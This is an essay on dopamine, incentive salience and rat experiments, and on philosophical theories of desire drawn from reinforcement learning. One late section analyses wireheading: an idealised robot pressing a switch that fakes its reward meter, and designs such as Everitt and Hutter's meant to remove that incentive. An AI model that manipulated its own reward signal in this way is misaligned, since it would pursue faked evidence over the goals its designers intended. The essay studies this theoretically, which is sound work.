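Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge (2009), in *Dissecting components of reward*, separate "wanting" from learning and from "liking", the pleasure of getting something. Rats can't describe pleasure, so researchers film how they react to tastes. Rats stick out their tongues and lick their paws at sweet tastes, and gape and shake their heads at nasty ones. Berridge and Robinson write in *Liking, Wanting, and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction* that the brain systems behind "wanting" are large and robust and include dopamine, while those behind "liking" are smaller and more fragile and don't depend on dopamine.

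Addiction is their most important example. They think repeated drug use can leave the dopamine system over-responsive, so that cues for the drug trigger strong "wanting" for years. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009) describes addicts who know the drug won't be very pleasant and isn't worth it, and who wish to abstain, but who still "want" it when they encounter a cue. These addicts expect little reward and are roughly right, so a false belief about how good the drug will be doesn't explain their "wanting".

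Berridge and Robinson's claim that dopamine makes cues attractive has held up better than their denial that it is involved in learning, because artificial dopamine bursts do produce learning. That result is still compatible with incentive salience, since the bursts might work by making the cue attractive. To test whether dopamine teaches a prediction or makes the cue attractive, an experiment needs a cue that is equally informative to all the animals but more attractive to some than to others.

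### The lever and the food tray

*A selective role for dopamine in stimulus–reward learning* (Flagel, Clark and colleagues, 2011) provides that comparison, using two lines of rats that the laboratory had bred for how much they moved about in a new place. In each trial, a lit lever slid into the cage for eight seconds and withdrew, and then a food pellet dropped into a tray, whatever the rat did. Rats from the more active line learned to rush to the lever and touch it, which psychologists call sign-tracking. Rats from the less active line learned to go to the tray and wait there, which they call goal-tracking.

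Both lines of rats learned at about the same rate, which Flagel and colleagues take to mean that the lever predicted food equally well for both. Rats that got the lever and the pellets at unrelated times learned neither response. But the two lines differed in how much they would do for the lever itself. In a later test without food, rats could bring the lever out for two seconds by poking their noses into one hole. Trained rats of both lines poked more than their control groups, but the increase was larger in the sign-trackers.

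Flagel and colleagues then measured dopamine in the core of the nucleus accumbens, a region important for motivation, over six training sessions. In sign-trackers, release in response to the lever grew and release in response to the pellet shrank, as in Schultz's monkeys. In goal-trackers, neither changed much, even though the pellet was no longer a surprise. There were only five rats in each group, but ordinary rats that fell into the two types showed the same patterns.

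In another experiment, Flagel and colleagues gave rats a drug that blocks dopamine receptors before each of seven sessions. The drug suppressed approaches to both the lever and the food tray. In an eighth session without the drug, the goal-tracking line went to the tray as reliably as rats that had never had the drug, so they had been learning without showing it. The other line still didn't approach the lever. Rats therefore seem to need normal dopamine transmission to come to find the lever attractive, but not to learn that it predicts food.

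The recordings covered only one region, and Flagel and colleagues accept that goal-trackers may have prediction errors elsewhere. The drug result is harder to dismiss because the drug acted on the whole brain. *A potential role for the paraventricular nucleus of the thalamus* describes later work in which dopamine in the accumbens core was necessary for learning and showing sign-tracking, but not for learning or showing goal-tracking. The single-neuron recordings in *Sign Tracking and Goal Tracking Are Characterized by Distinct Patterns* partly match the dopamine difference. In *Dopamine receptor sensitivity and Pavlovian conditioned approach*, rats that were more sensitive to a drug acting on one type of dopamine receptor were more likely to sign-track.

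A more serious objection is that the two kinds of rat may not have learned the same prediction. Goal-trackers may have a model that includes the food, as a planner does, while sign-trackers may have only a cached value for the lever. The contrast would then be between two ways of predicting, not between predicting and wanting. *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation* supports this objection, because goal-tracking fell after the food was devalued and sign-tracking didn't. But no rat in that study was a pure sign-tracker, perhaps because the study used sugar water instead of pellets, and *Impacts of inter-trial interval duration on a computational model of sign-tracking* notes that a later study has contested the result. Even if the objection is right, some rats learned that the lever meant food and were not much drawn to the lever, so an agent can accurately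 predict reward from a cue without being strongly drawn to the cue.

### A cue for something disgusting

If "wanting" were just a learned value, a cue that had only ever predicted something unpleasant should never attract an animal until the animal had a better experience with it. *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013) reports a test of this with salt, in 12 rats fitted with tubes that delivered liquid straight into their mouths. When one lever came out of the wall with a particular sound, the rat got a pulse of 9% salt solution, about three times as salty as the sea. A lever on the opposite wall, with a different sound, came before sugar solution, and a third lever was followed by nothing.

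The rats quickly learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the far wall. After at least 50 pairings, Robinson and Berridge injected the rats with two drugs that made their bodies react as if they were short of sodium, a state the rats had never been in. The next day the researchers brought the levers out again without giving any salt, so the rats couldn't learn that it now tasted good.

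The rats went to the salt lever the first time it appeared, and within seconds they were sniffing, nibbling and grasping it. They pressed it over ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the sugar lever didn't change, and they still ignored the third lever. Over 80% of them also made the facial movements of "liking" while the salt lever was out.

Later that day the rats got the very salty solution itself, and they reacted to it mostly as they would to something sweet. Overnight they drank about 21 millilitres of a milder salt solution, compared with under 3 normally. Once their sodium levels had recovered, the lever became partly repulsive again, although they hadn't tasted the very salty solution since.

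In separate rats, Robinson and Berridge measured Fos, a protein that builds up in recently active neurons. It rose most when the salt lever and the sodium shortage occurred together, especially in the nucleus accumbens. The shortage alone produced smaller increases in fewer regions. This fits the idea that the brain combines the cue with the body's state, but Fos can't show which neurons made the rats approach. The group was also small, and Robinson and Berridge concede that learning to approach the sugar lever may have made it easier for a second lever to become attractive.

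The experiment is like a devaluation test in reverse, because the outcome improved without any new experience of it. A critic with a cached value would have failed, because the stored value for the salt lever was still negative. Yet the rats' approach to the lever wasn't goal-directed in Heyes and Dickinson's sense either, because the salt had always come whether or not a rat touched the lever. Robinson and Berridge also cite experiments in which sodium-deprived rats did not work for salt until they had tasted it in that state. An animal's attraction to a cue can thus change before its deliberate choices do.

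### Adding the body to the formula

Zhang and colleagues added one term to temporal-difference learning to account for such results. They keep the learned values as they are and adjust the reward associated with the cue, r, by a factor κ (kappa) that represents the body's present state. At κ = 1, the state is the same as during training. In the version they use when a cue turns from bad to good,

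"wanting" = r + log κ + γV(s′)

Suppose the salt lever has a learned value of −1.3, all of it from r. In the usual state, log κ is 0 and the lever repels the rat. If sodium shortage raises κ to 10, log κ is about 2.3, and adding it to −1.3 raises "wanting" to about 1.0. For ordinary hunger, Zhang and colleagues multiply r by κ instead, so a food cue worth 1.3 would fall to 0.13 in a full rat with κ at 0.1. Multiplying wouldn't work for salt, because −1.3 times any positive κ is still negative.

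They describe a "firewall" between learning and motivation. A hungry or drugged animal's "wanting" can change from one minute to the next while its learned predictions stay the same. The two agree when the body is in the same state as during training, so ordinary laboratory experiments rarely distinguish between them.

The model is limited because κ has to affect the salt lever but not the sugar lever, and the number −1.3 doesn't record that the lever was linked to salt. The rat must also remember what the lever predicts. Robinson and Berridge accept this, and say that the rat needs a kind of model-based information, namely a memory of the salty taste. This differs from ordinary planning, which would rely on the rat's memories of how good the taste was, and those were all bad.

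Successor features would also explain the change. If the rat predicts 1 unit of saltiness from the lever and the weight on saltiness is −1.3, the lever is worth −1.3. When the body changes the weight to 1, the lever is worth 1, even though the predicted saltiness is the same. This also explains why the sugar lever was unaffected. If dopamine simply made an animal more vigorous in everything, the response to the sugar lever should have increased too.

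*Hedonic Loops and Taming RL* similarly proposes that the brain learns a separate value function for each kind of reward and adds them up according to current need. It argues that this needs no planning, since insects also adjust what they seek to their bodily needs and have no cortex to plan with. A commenter replies that the salt rats were probably imagining the taste and how it would feel. The salt experiment doesn't settle this, because either mechanism would produce an immediate change.

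### Value, effort and ramps

In the incentive salience theory, dopamine contributes to motivation but is not a value estimate. Other researchers have argued that dopamine does signal the estimate itself. Hamid and colleagues (2016) measured dopamine in rats choosing between two options whose chances of reward kept changing. Over several minutes, dopamine rose and fell with the rats' recent reward rate and with how readily they started the next trial. Within a trial, it climbed as the reward came nearer. Stimulating dopamine neurons at the start of a trial made the rats begin work sooner, and stimulating them after a choice made the rats more likely to repeat it.

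On this evidence, dopamine both motivates work now and drives learning that affects later behaviour. Mohebi and colleagues (2019) found that, in rats, dopamine release in the accumbens core tracked how much reward the animals had reason to expect, but the firing of the neurons that supply that region did not. To explain how dopamine could have both roles, they proposed that firing carries the error used for learning, and that local signals at the ends of the neurons' fibres control the release that motivates work.

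Kim and colleagues (2020) replied that a slow climb, or ramp, in dopamine can itself be a prediction error. They put mice in a virtual corridor that led to a reward and sometimes moved them suddenly closer to it. If such a jump raises the estimated value from 0.5 to 0.8, a dopamine signal that carries value should rise to the new level and stay there, while one that carries the error should spike by about 0.3 and then fall back. They found signals that fitted the error, and they found ramps in the neurons' firing as well as in dopamine release.

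That result weakens the case that ramps are values, but it doesn't explain why the ramps occur. If the mouse had learned the corridor perfectly, each step closer would be exactly as good as expected and every error would be 0. One suggested explanation is that the mouse is slightly uncertain about where it is, and what it sees keeps correcting its estimate. Kim's result also doesn't rule out a role for dopamine in motivation, since an error signal can also speed up work. Halbout, Marshall and colleagues (2019) add evidence for such a role in *Mesolimbic dopamine projections mediate cue-motivated reward seeking but not reward retrieval*. They found that dopamine pathways in rats support reward seeking triggered by a cue, but aren't necessary for going to collect the reward.

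### Errors about things other than reward

A reward prediction error should be 0 when no reward is involved, but dopamine also helps animals learn about neutral events. In *Dopamine transients are sufficient and necessary for acquisition of model-based associations*, Sharpe, Chang and colleagues (2017) taught rats that one neutral cue, A, came before another, X. They then presented A together with a new cue, C, and followed both with X. Because A already predicted X, rats normally learn little about C. But when the experimenters briefly activated dopamine neurons as X appeared, the rats learned that C came before X. After X was later paired with food, C also made these rats look for food, which showed that they had learned the link.

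Another experiment recorded dopamine neurons directly in fourteen rats. The rats first learned that one neutral cue preceded a second, and then that the second preceded a reward. The first cue had never come before a reward, so its cached value should still have been 0. The neurons responded to it anyway, which implies that the signal includes values the rats had inferred.

Gardner, Schoenbaum and Gershman (2018) proposed a single framework for such findings, in which dopamine signals errors in predicting many features of the world, including reward. Their model uses the successor representation, so each feature has its own prediction and error. On this view, a dopamine burst can mean that something was better than expected or just that it was unexpected, and the signal resembles the errors that trained the Critterbot's thousands of predictions more than the error of a single reward critic.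 If so, the difference between predicting something and wanting it has to come from elsewhere, such as the weights that the body puts on each feature.

Actions can have prediction errors too. Greenstreet and colleagues (2025) studied mice that learned to go left or right according to a sound. In the tail of the striatum, dopamine rose when a mouse moved, and rose less as the sound came to predict the movement. The size of the rise did not depend on the reward. Greenstreet and colleagues argue that the signal strengthens whatever action the mouse usually takes after a given sound. A mouse could therefore form a stable habit from a signal that contains no information about value, although reward would still have to establish which action it usually takes. This is another reason not to infer from dopamine-based learning that an animal wants the reward each time it acts.

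### Is it a prediction error at all?

Jeong and colleagues (2022) reject the prediction-error account of dopamine. They propose that when something important happens, an animal works out what reliably came before it, much as someone with food poisoning thinks back over what she ate. They argue that dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning. In one of their tests, mice got identical drops of sugar water at random times. The dopamine response grew with experience, which a prediction-error account does not explain.

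Defenders of the standard theory reply that it is more flexible than these tests assume. Qian and colleagues (2025) showed that temporal-difference learning can reproduce results of this kind if the model also represents the time between trials, when the animal may be learning to expect rewards from its surroundings. But nobody knows how the brain represents a situation, so theorists can fit many different results by changing the representation they assume. Schultz and colleagues acknowledged this uncertainty about their own model of time in 1997.

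Coddington and colleagues (2023) followed mice from their first trials. Their data fitted a model in which the mouse adjusts its behaviour directly, without learning values first, and dopamine sets the rate of learning instead of supplying the error. If they are right, the learning they studied may not involve a critic, in which case it would have no value estimate to classify as a belief or a desire. Reinforcement-learning methods that do without a critic are a rough parallel.

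Even researchers who accept prediction errors no longer agree on a single signal. *Dopamine error signal to actively cope with lack of expected reward* reports that some dopamine neurons in rats fire more when an expected reward fails to come and less when an unexpected one arrives, the opposite of the neurons Schultz described. The increase accompanied more active switching to the next opportunity. By 2025, when *The curious case of dopaminergic prediction errors and learning associative information* reviewed learning "beyond value", researchers were arguing about what the errors are for as well as whether they exist, and the dispute was still open in 2026. Reward prediction error remains the standard account of dopamine's short bursts, but few of the experiments described here fit a version in which dopamine does nothing else.

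### From brains to artificial critics

An engineer gives a robot its reward as a number, through a dedicated channel. Juechems and Summerfield point out in *Where does value come from?* that animals receive no such number. An animal gets only sensations, such as the taste of an apple, and has to work out from its own state what they are worth.

Dopamine responses to salt fit an older idea in which reward is a step towards a target inside the body. Suppose an animal's water level is 6 and its target is 10. A drink that adds 1 cuts the distance from 4 to 3, for a reward of 1. At a level of 10, the same drink would take the animal 1 past its target, for a reward of −1. In *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, rats' dopamine neurons normally fired below their resting rate when the rats tasted salt, but after sodium depletion salt produced larger peaks than sugar did. *Homeostatic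 Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* reproduces such responses by giving an ordinary reinforcement learner a measure of bodily need.

So whether an agent wants its reward means something different for the rat and the robot. A rat wants salt when its own body needs sodium, and "reward" is a theorist's name for how well the salt meets that need. The robot with the meter can want charge, the meter's reading, or neither. It usually has nothing like κ, so if its designers come to want something different from it, the critic's estimate changes only with more training.

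A cue's attractiveness can differ from the reward it predicts, and this finding does carry over. For the goal-trackers, the lever predicted food without becoming very attractive, and for the salt rats, the lever became attractive even though their past experience with it was bad. Anyone who claims that a state must be a desire because it accurately predicts reward has to explain why that inference fails in rats.

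We can't learn from the rats whether a given machine's value estimates only predict reward or also make it attractive. An engineer can see from UNREAL's code that no action depends on its pixel-control estimates, and no finding about the nucleus accumbens could change that. In a large language model, where nobody can read the wiring, terms borrowed from neuroscience can mislead. Xu and colleagues call some units in a language model "dopamine neurons", but the name is not evidence that those units make anything attractive to the model. Brain researchers still disagree about how much real dopamine neurons make things attractive.

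The salt experiment is more useful as a design to copy. It kept the prediction fixed, changed what the predicted thing was worth, and measured the first response after the change. Gilg and colleagues' prompt about cheese came close to this design with Gemma.

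## Theories of desire built on reward learning

Several philosophers have used the science of reward learning to explain what a desire is. They agree that people and animals learn in roughly the way the robot at the fork does, but disagree about which part of the process is the desire. Some say it is whatever makes a thing count as a reward, and others say it is the learned estimate of value. A third group treats the estimate as a belief about what is valuable, which reward signals help to correct. Each view therefore implies a different answer to whether the critic values reward or only predicts it.

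### Wanting something as treating it as a reward

Tim Schroeder set out the reward theory of desire in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) and developed it with Nomy Arpaly in *In Praise of Desire* (2014). On this theory, to want something for its own sake is to treat it as a reward, and a reward is whatever sets off a particular kind of learning. In their example, an inexperienced dancer named Juan steps back when his partner moves towards him, and the partner smiles. If Juan's brain responds to the smile by strengthening that step, then the smile, or something it stands for, such as approval, is a reward for him, and he wants it.

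Arpaly and Schroeder argue by analogy with water. People knew water as the clear liquid in rivers long before chemists discovered that it is H₂O. Similarly, we know desires as whatever causes certain actions, feelings and thoughts, and science has to find out what that is. Arpaly and Schroeder think it is the brain's reward system. People still have desires when they are asleep, so a desire must be a lasting feature of how that system is connected, not a passing burst of activity. Because of this connection, perceiving or thinking of the desired thing would help to produce a reward signal. Pober compares this to a light bulb, which stays wired to its switch whether or not it is on.

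On Arpaly and Schroeder's theory, the critic has no desires. They considered locating desire in expected reward but rejected the idea: "Predictions are true or false; they make claims about how the world will be." Desires don't make claims, so a prediction can't be a desire. They think this argument doesn't rule out the reward an animal receives, because that reward determines how rewarding the thing is to the animal and so can't be a false claim about it.

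The theory has odd results for machines. Haas quotes Schroeder's definition, which requires the agent to use its capacity to represent a thing in making that thing a reward. The robot at the fork gets its reward from a meter that bypasses its perception, so on a strict reading it has no intrinsic desires, whatever its critic does. AlphaZero comes closer to having them, since it works out who has won from its own representation of the board. The theory also implies that the frozen robot wants nothing, because nothing can set off learning in it any more. A defender can accept this result and compare the frozen robot to Radioman, who turns on radios without wanting them on.

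### Marge, Homer and the timing of desire

Pober accepts that desires are states of the reward system but thinks Arpaly and Schroeder chose the wrong ones. In one of his examples, Marge has never eaten frog legs and feels sick at the thought of them, but she tries some to avoid upsetting her host and loves them. In another, Homer loved Milky Way bars as a child. He buys one as an adult, and his mouth waters as he unwraps it, but he finds it much too sweet. The reward theory seems to imply that Marge wanted frog legs all along and that Homer hasn't wanted a Milky Way since childhood.

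The theory can explain these cases if people are often wrong about what they want. Perhaps Marge always wanted things that taste like chicken and didn't know that frog legs do. Homer may have wanted a taste he remembered and wrongly believed the bar would provide it. Pober doesn't consider the cases decisive, but he thinks it is more natural to say that Marge acquired a desire at dinner and that Homer really wanted the bar.

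Pober's argument from timing is stronger. People try to get things before they have them, but the brain registers a received reward only when it arrives, which is too late to cause the trying. Expected reward rises as soon as a cue appears, as the monkeys' dopamine response did when they saw the light that came before the juice. Pober thinks the desire that moves someone at a particular moment is a standing desire that has become active. If only expected reward can become active in time, standing desires must be states of expected reward too. On his revised theory, to want something is to expect, through the reward system, that it will be rewarding. This is different from believing it will be, so Homer's watering mouth is better evidence of his desire than anything he might say.

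Arpaly and Schroeder could reply that a desire can cause action indirectly. A liking for juice explains why the monkey's predictions came to be about juice, even if the predictions make it reach for the lever. But then the state that moves the monkey isn't a desire, and Pober objects to this.

He also has to answer their argument that predictions can't be desires because predictions are true or false. He borrows a distinction from the philosopher Bence Nanay between what a mental state represents and what its owner should do with it. Someone can believe that it will be sunny in Boston tomorrow and also want it to be. The belief and the desire have the same content, which is false if the day is cloudy. If she sees clouds, she should give up the belief, but the desire would give her a reason to use a weather-control machine if she had one. So a desire can have the content of a prediction. This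 removes an objection to calling the critic's estimate a desire, but it doesn't show that the estimate is one, since the learning rule treats it as a belief, while the rest of the agent may treat it as a desire.

The two theories differ on blame. Arpaly and Schroeder hold that we should judge people by their intrinsic desires. They argue that addictive drugs make the brain predict too much reward, so an addict is driven more strongly than her desire for the drug can explain, and she is less to blame. If Pober is right, the inflated prediction is part of the desire and this argument fails, though there may be other reasons to excuse her. Pober points out that both theories rely on an interpretation of the evidence that Berridge and Robinson, who collected much of it, don't share. They think the drug changes how attractive its cues are. If so, the extra drive is neither received nor predicted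 reward, and both theories leave it out.

The rats that suddenly approached the salt lever are also a problem for Pober. They had learned to expect salt to be unpleasant, and they hadn't tasted it since their bodies ran short of sodium. The original theory easily explains this, because salt would now act as a reward, so the rats wanted it. Pober would have to say that their expectation changed with the state of their bodies before they tasted salt again.

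The argument from timing therefore supports identifying desire with expected reward, while the salt experiment supports identifying it with what would be rewarding on receipt. Perhaps no single state does everything we associate with desire. Philosophers who use this method hold that if a term turns out to cover two different things, as "jade" covers two minerals, scientists should stop using it. Paul Griffiths has argued that "emotion" is such a term. The evidence isn't strong enough to settle whether "desire" is one too, and neuroscientists still disagree about what the dopamine system computes.

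### The estimate as the motive

Schroeder acknowledges that his theory covers only things people want for their own sake, so it doesn't explain wanting to take the bus in order to help the environment. Haas proposes a wider theory that does. In her theory, an organism wants something when it attributes reward or expected value to that thing through a process below the level of conscious thought. A coffee drinker attributes reward to drinking coffee and expected value to grinding the beans, and so wants to do both. By this definition, the critic's estimate for the bell could be a desire for the bell.

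Haas (2023), in *The Evaluative Mind*, calls this process valuation and argues that its function is selection. Her most surprising evidence comes from binocular rivalry, in which a person shown a different picture in each eye sees the two alternately rather than as a mixture. When experimenters link one picture to a reward, people tend to see it first or for longer, and when they link one to a punishment, the other tends to dominate. Haas concludes that valuation affects even what we perceive. She also notes that people are better at remembering to do things when a reward depends on it, and that people with Parkinson's disease, which damages the reward system, are worse at remembering to do things. The Parkinson's evidence is weaker because the disease affects much else. Haas claims only that valuation occurs throughout the mind, not that everything in the mind depends on it.

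Sripada defends a similar view, which he calls valuationism. *Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx 2026) briefly summarises it as the view that minds contain simple value representations, not made of concepts, which track expected value and steer behaviour. Sripada treats these representations as predictions that also move the agent, while the reward function fixes its ultimate aims. He imagines an agent whose reward function favours cheese over grapes. If its value estimates are accurate and it makes no mistakes, it can only choose cheese, though it might otherwise end up with grapes by accident or through ignorance.

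On this view, not everything a person wants is innate. Sripada describes a process of attachment, in which a child who enjoys being with his father and friends, and watching athletes, comes to care about the Detroit Lions, an American football team. The team itself then becomes a source of reward for him. The child was born with the ability to become attached to something through companionship and displays of athletic skill.

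The main difficulty for this view is that it may count too many estimates as desires. An accurate critic whose estimates affect nothing would still attribute expected value to the bell, so by Haas's definition it would want to reach the bell. Haas can answer that valuation exists to guide selection, and an estimate that guides no selection doesn't serve that purpose. This is a good answer, but it means that an estimate counts as a desire partly because of how the agent uses it.

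The definition also needs a zero point to separate wanting from aversion. In a task that never ends, adding a positive constant to every reward raises all the values equally and changes no choices. But it could raise a state's value from −4 to 6, and the agent would then seem to have gone from disliking the state to wanting it. Stored values also persist after an action stops being useful. Someone whose coffee machine has broken may still have a high stored value for grinding beans, and on this theory she still wants to grind them. That may be right, since people often find themselves reaching for the grinder in that situation.

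### Values in the list of options

A critic can only assign values to the situations that its agent tells apart. Aronowitz argues in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* that some of a person's values lie in how she divides up situations. Her example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and later became an atheist. Masha no longer thinks it matters whether she eats meat and dairy together. But she still counts each day from sunset, and when planning lunch she asks, "Should I have meat or dairy?" If she asked instead whether to have something spicy, she might choose a different lunch. Aronowitz concludes that Masha is ambivalent, and still cares in one way about rules that she has given up in another.

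In reinforcement learning, an agent's state space is the set of situations and actions it distinguishes. The robot whose sensors can't distinguish the bell from the lamp gives both a value of 0.75. If it chooses by that value, it has no reason to turn left, even though its reward function still assigns more reward to the left pad.

One could reply that an agent's state space only reflects what it values. Suppose an engineer is building a robot to find its way through hedge mazes. She picks the reward first and then looks for the best simplified picture of the maze. The worth of a simplified picture c is

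VOR(c) = U(π_c) − C(c)

where U(π_c) is the expected return from the best plan the robot can make with that picture and C(c) is the cost of computing with it. A robot that walks through the maze needs only a floor plan, while one that trims the hedges also needs their heights. We could guess each robot's job from its map, but the map tells us about the robot's values only because the engineer chose it to suit the reward. Aronowitz accepts this for such robots, and her argument doesn't apply to ideal agents with no limits on computation.

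Aronowitz argues that people's ways of dividing up the world have causes other than their present rewards. In one experiment, French and German speakers watched videos and pressed a key whenever they thought a new event began. French tends to use a new verb when something moving changes direction, and the French speakers were more likely than the German speakers to press the key at those moments. Revising one's divisions after every change in values would also be slow and risky, so old ones tend to survive. Aronowitz argues that the divisions therefore contain information about a person's values that present rewards don't, and that they are part of what the person values.

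Aronowitz's other example is Hamza, who always picks the option he thinks is best for birds. When buying windows, he compares single and double panes and picks double, which are slightly safer for birds. He knows a visible coating matters much more, but he doesn't think to compare windows by coating. On a simple reward theory, Hamza cares about birds and has made a planning mistake. Aronowitz thinks that if he keeps doing this, he is ambivalent about birds and could resolve the conflict by changing either his planning or his concern. Her view also gives people a way to learn new values. Zaid, who doesn't care about birds, picks up his bird-loving brother's way of seeing things, which gives him a reason to start caring. She admits she isn't sure this verdict is intuitive.

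The experiment with French speakers shows that the argument is incomplete, because someone who marks a new event when a person turns a corner doesn't necessarily care about corners. Similarly, pixel control helped shape the features UNREAL uses to represent its games, so those features come partly from something other than the game's reward. It would be strange to conclude that UNREAL partly values flickering pixels. The divisions an agent makes can affect what it pursues, but a division isn't a value just because something other than reward caused it.

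### Reward as evidence

De Font-Reaulx starts from a puzzle about what reward is in people. It has to be simple enough to teach an infant, as a sweet taste is, but it also has to be what a person ultimately wants. If people ultimately want only simple signals, then love and science are only ways of getting those signals, and the best life would be spent pressing a button that produces them. If reward is instead success at goals that people acquire, such as proving a famous conjecture, then we need to explain how they acquire those goals. Learning seems to need a reward to aim at, but on this view the reward depends on goals that have not yet been learned.

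He solves this by separating the reward signal from what the mind is trying to get, which he calls basic value. The reward signal is evidence of basic value. He compares this to vision, where we see how far away something is, not the pattern of light on the retina that is evidence of the distance. Similarly, a value estimate is about basic value, and the reward signal only helps to correct the estimate.

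The formal version adds a hidden parameter, θ (theta), to the usual model. Each possible θ gives a function u_θ(s, a, s′), the basic value of taking action a in state s and arriving in s′. The agent can't see the true setting, θ*. After each step it gets an observation o, such as a reward signal, and uses Bayes's rule to revise b, its degree of belief in each θ:

new b(θ) is proportional to P(o | s, a, s′, θ) × b(θ)

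Its value estimate is an average over the possibilities:

V(s) = b(θ₁) V₁(s) + b(θ₂) V₂(s) + …

Here V₁(s) is the long-run basic value of the state if θ₁ is true, and so on.

Suppose the robot thinks the left pad may be good, with a basic value of 1, or poor, with a basic value of 0.2. A good pad makes the meter read high 80% of the time, and a poor one 20% of the time. If the robot starts out thinking the two equally likely, its estimate for the pad is 0.6. After one high reading, its belief that the pad is good rises to 0.8 and its estimate to 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84. After another, the estimate is about 0.95. The estimate is a belief in the ordinary sense, because it is about the pad and evidence about the pad corrects it.

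An agent doesn't have to calculate probabilities to learn this way. De Font-Reaulx points out that an ordinary critic can use the observation in place of the reward:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [o + γV(s′) − V(s)]

If the critic keeps a separate entry for each state, its estimates converge to the true long-run basic value provided that the signal is right on average:

E[o | s, a, s′] = u_θ*(s, a, s′)

The usual conditions on step sizes and experience still apply. Suppose the right pad is worth 0.5 and its meter reads 1.2 half the time and −0.2 the other half. Neither reading is correct, but they average 0.5, so the critic learns the correct value. If the meter always reads 1.2, the critic settles on 1.2 and the robot prefers the wrong pad. De Font-Reaulx's own example of failure is an agent for whom healthy eating has basic value but whose signal responds to sugar.

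### Why such an agent would ignore the switch

An agent that reasons about its evidence has no motive to fake it. Suppose the robot knows that a switch makes the meter read high regardless of the pad's value. After the robot presses the switch, a high reading is equally likely whether the pad is good or poor, so the reading doesn't change the robot's belief about the pad. De Font-Reaulx compares a manufactured reward to an optical illusion whose cause we know. Other information can also correct the estimate directly. He describes wanting a donut, reading that it has 600 calories, and wanting it less.

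However, the agent that converges by ordinary learning differs from the agent that ignores the switch. An ordinary critic has no information about where its readings come from. If the switch gives a reading of 10 but has no basic value, the signal is no longer right on average, and the critic will learn to value the switch, as the robot with cached values did.

Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter proposed a similar design in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Their idealised agent uses reward to learn a utility function instead of trying to maximise reward. To remove the incentive to wirehead, they also had to restrict the agent's actions with a rule defined in terms of its beliefs. Otherwise, an agent that updates on a faked reward as if it were genuine could expect faking it to produce evidence of high utility.

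The agent's behavior also depends on which hypotheses it considers. Suppose the robot can see the meter and thinks high readings themselves might have basic value. Its experience at the pads fits that hypothesis as well as the hypothesis that charge has basic value. A belief of just over 0.1 in the first hypothesis is enough to make the robot press the switch, the same threshold as for the weight the earlier planner gave to the reading. De Font-Reaulx's agent avoids this only if it treats the reading as evidence from the start and nearly rules out valuing it for its own sake.

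Sripada's parallel between the reward function and a standard of accuracy suggests that something like this has to be fixed in advance. He uses the parallel to reject the idea that an agent could start with any reward function and converge on the right aims, as Bayesian reasoners with different starting beliefs can converge on the truth. De Font-Reaulx can answer that he has moved the fixed standard from the reward signal to basic value. But his agent also needs to know how likely each signal is under each θ. If it starts out certain that sweetness shows high basic value, it can't learn otherwise from eating.

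### Whether there is anything to learn about

John Wentworth and David Lorell's *We Don’t Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* (2024) distinguishes learning from learning about. A system learns when it adapts its behaviour, and it learns about the world when it updates an internal picture to match the world. Wentworth and Lorell think that people learn about their own values, with reward as the evidence.

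Byrnes, who compared the learning rule to a demon that edits desires, objected in a comment that saying someone is learning about her values implies a fact about them that her beliefs approach over time. He agrees that desires shift as people learn and think but doesn't think they converge on anything. Someone who tries a strange food and likes it has learned what it tastes like, but it is hard to see what would make it true that she valued it all along.

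Wentworth and Lorell reply that the brain may model the world as if there were such values even if there aren't. In a follow-up post, *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, they compare values to a fictional character. Readers can learn things about Harry Potter that help them predict the next page, although he doesn't exist. In the same way, a person's values are real to the extent that assuming she has one consistent set of values makes her reward signals easier to predict. They point out that this is an empirical claim and that human rewards may not be consistent enough for it to hold.

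This lets them distinguish a change in values from a change in beliefs about values. If pregnancy changes what someone finds rewarding for years, her values have changed. If someone thought she wanted power whatever it took, but finds that she hates stepping on people and always would have, she has learned about values she already had. A drug rush is more like a fault in a television, which distorts the picture without changing what the programme is about.

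The test doesn't always give a clear answer, because two descriptions can fit the same rewards. If a man who loves singing finds it meaningless while he is ill, we can say that illness is distorting his rewards, or that he values singing only when he is healthy. A commenter on the follow-up post gives the example of the salt rats, which can be described either as coming to value salt or as having always valued a healthy balance in the body. Wentworth replies that we should choose the simpler description, but it isn't obvious which one is simpler.

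De Font-Reaulx faces a version of Byrnes's objection. He says that basic value doesn't have to exist outside the mind. Someone called Kurt might pursue holiness, and we could explain everything he does even if nothing in the world is holy. But the proof that learning converges assumes a true θ* that the signals match on average. If nothing makes one amount of holiness the right one, Kurt's estimates have nothing to converge on. In his dissertation, *The Pursuit of Value*, de Font-Reaulx says that evolution has plausibly tuned people to read these signals in a way that steers them towards what is good for them. If so, human estimates would have something to track, but that depends on our evolutionary history and doesn't follow from the mathematics.

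### Lewis's result

David Lewis argued in *Desire as Belief* (1988) against one version of the view that a belief can be a desire. That view may seem to follow if a value estimate is a belief about value and also moves the agent. For the simplest case, where everything is either good (worth 1) or not (worth 0), he attacked the thesis that how much someone wants a thing always equals how strongly she believes it would be good. He proved that this can't hold in general for someone who updates her beliefs on evidence and whose desires follow Jeffrey's formula.

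Take a woman deciding whether to accept a job. These are her degrees of belief:

| | The job is good | The job is bad |
|---|---|---|
| She takes it | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| She doesn't take it | 0.3 | 0.2 |

She believes to degree 0.6 that the job is good. By Jeffrey's formula, the desirability of taking it is its average worth in the cases where she takes it, which is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, the same as her degree of belief. Then a friend tells her, "If it's a bad job, you'll take it." She believes him, which rules out the case where the job is bad and she doesn't take it. Her belief that the job is good rises to 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, but the desirability of taking it stays at 0.6 because the friend's remark ruled out none of the cases in which she takes it. Similar news would make the two numbers differ whatever values she started with, unless she was already certain about the relevant claims.

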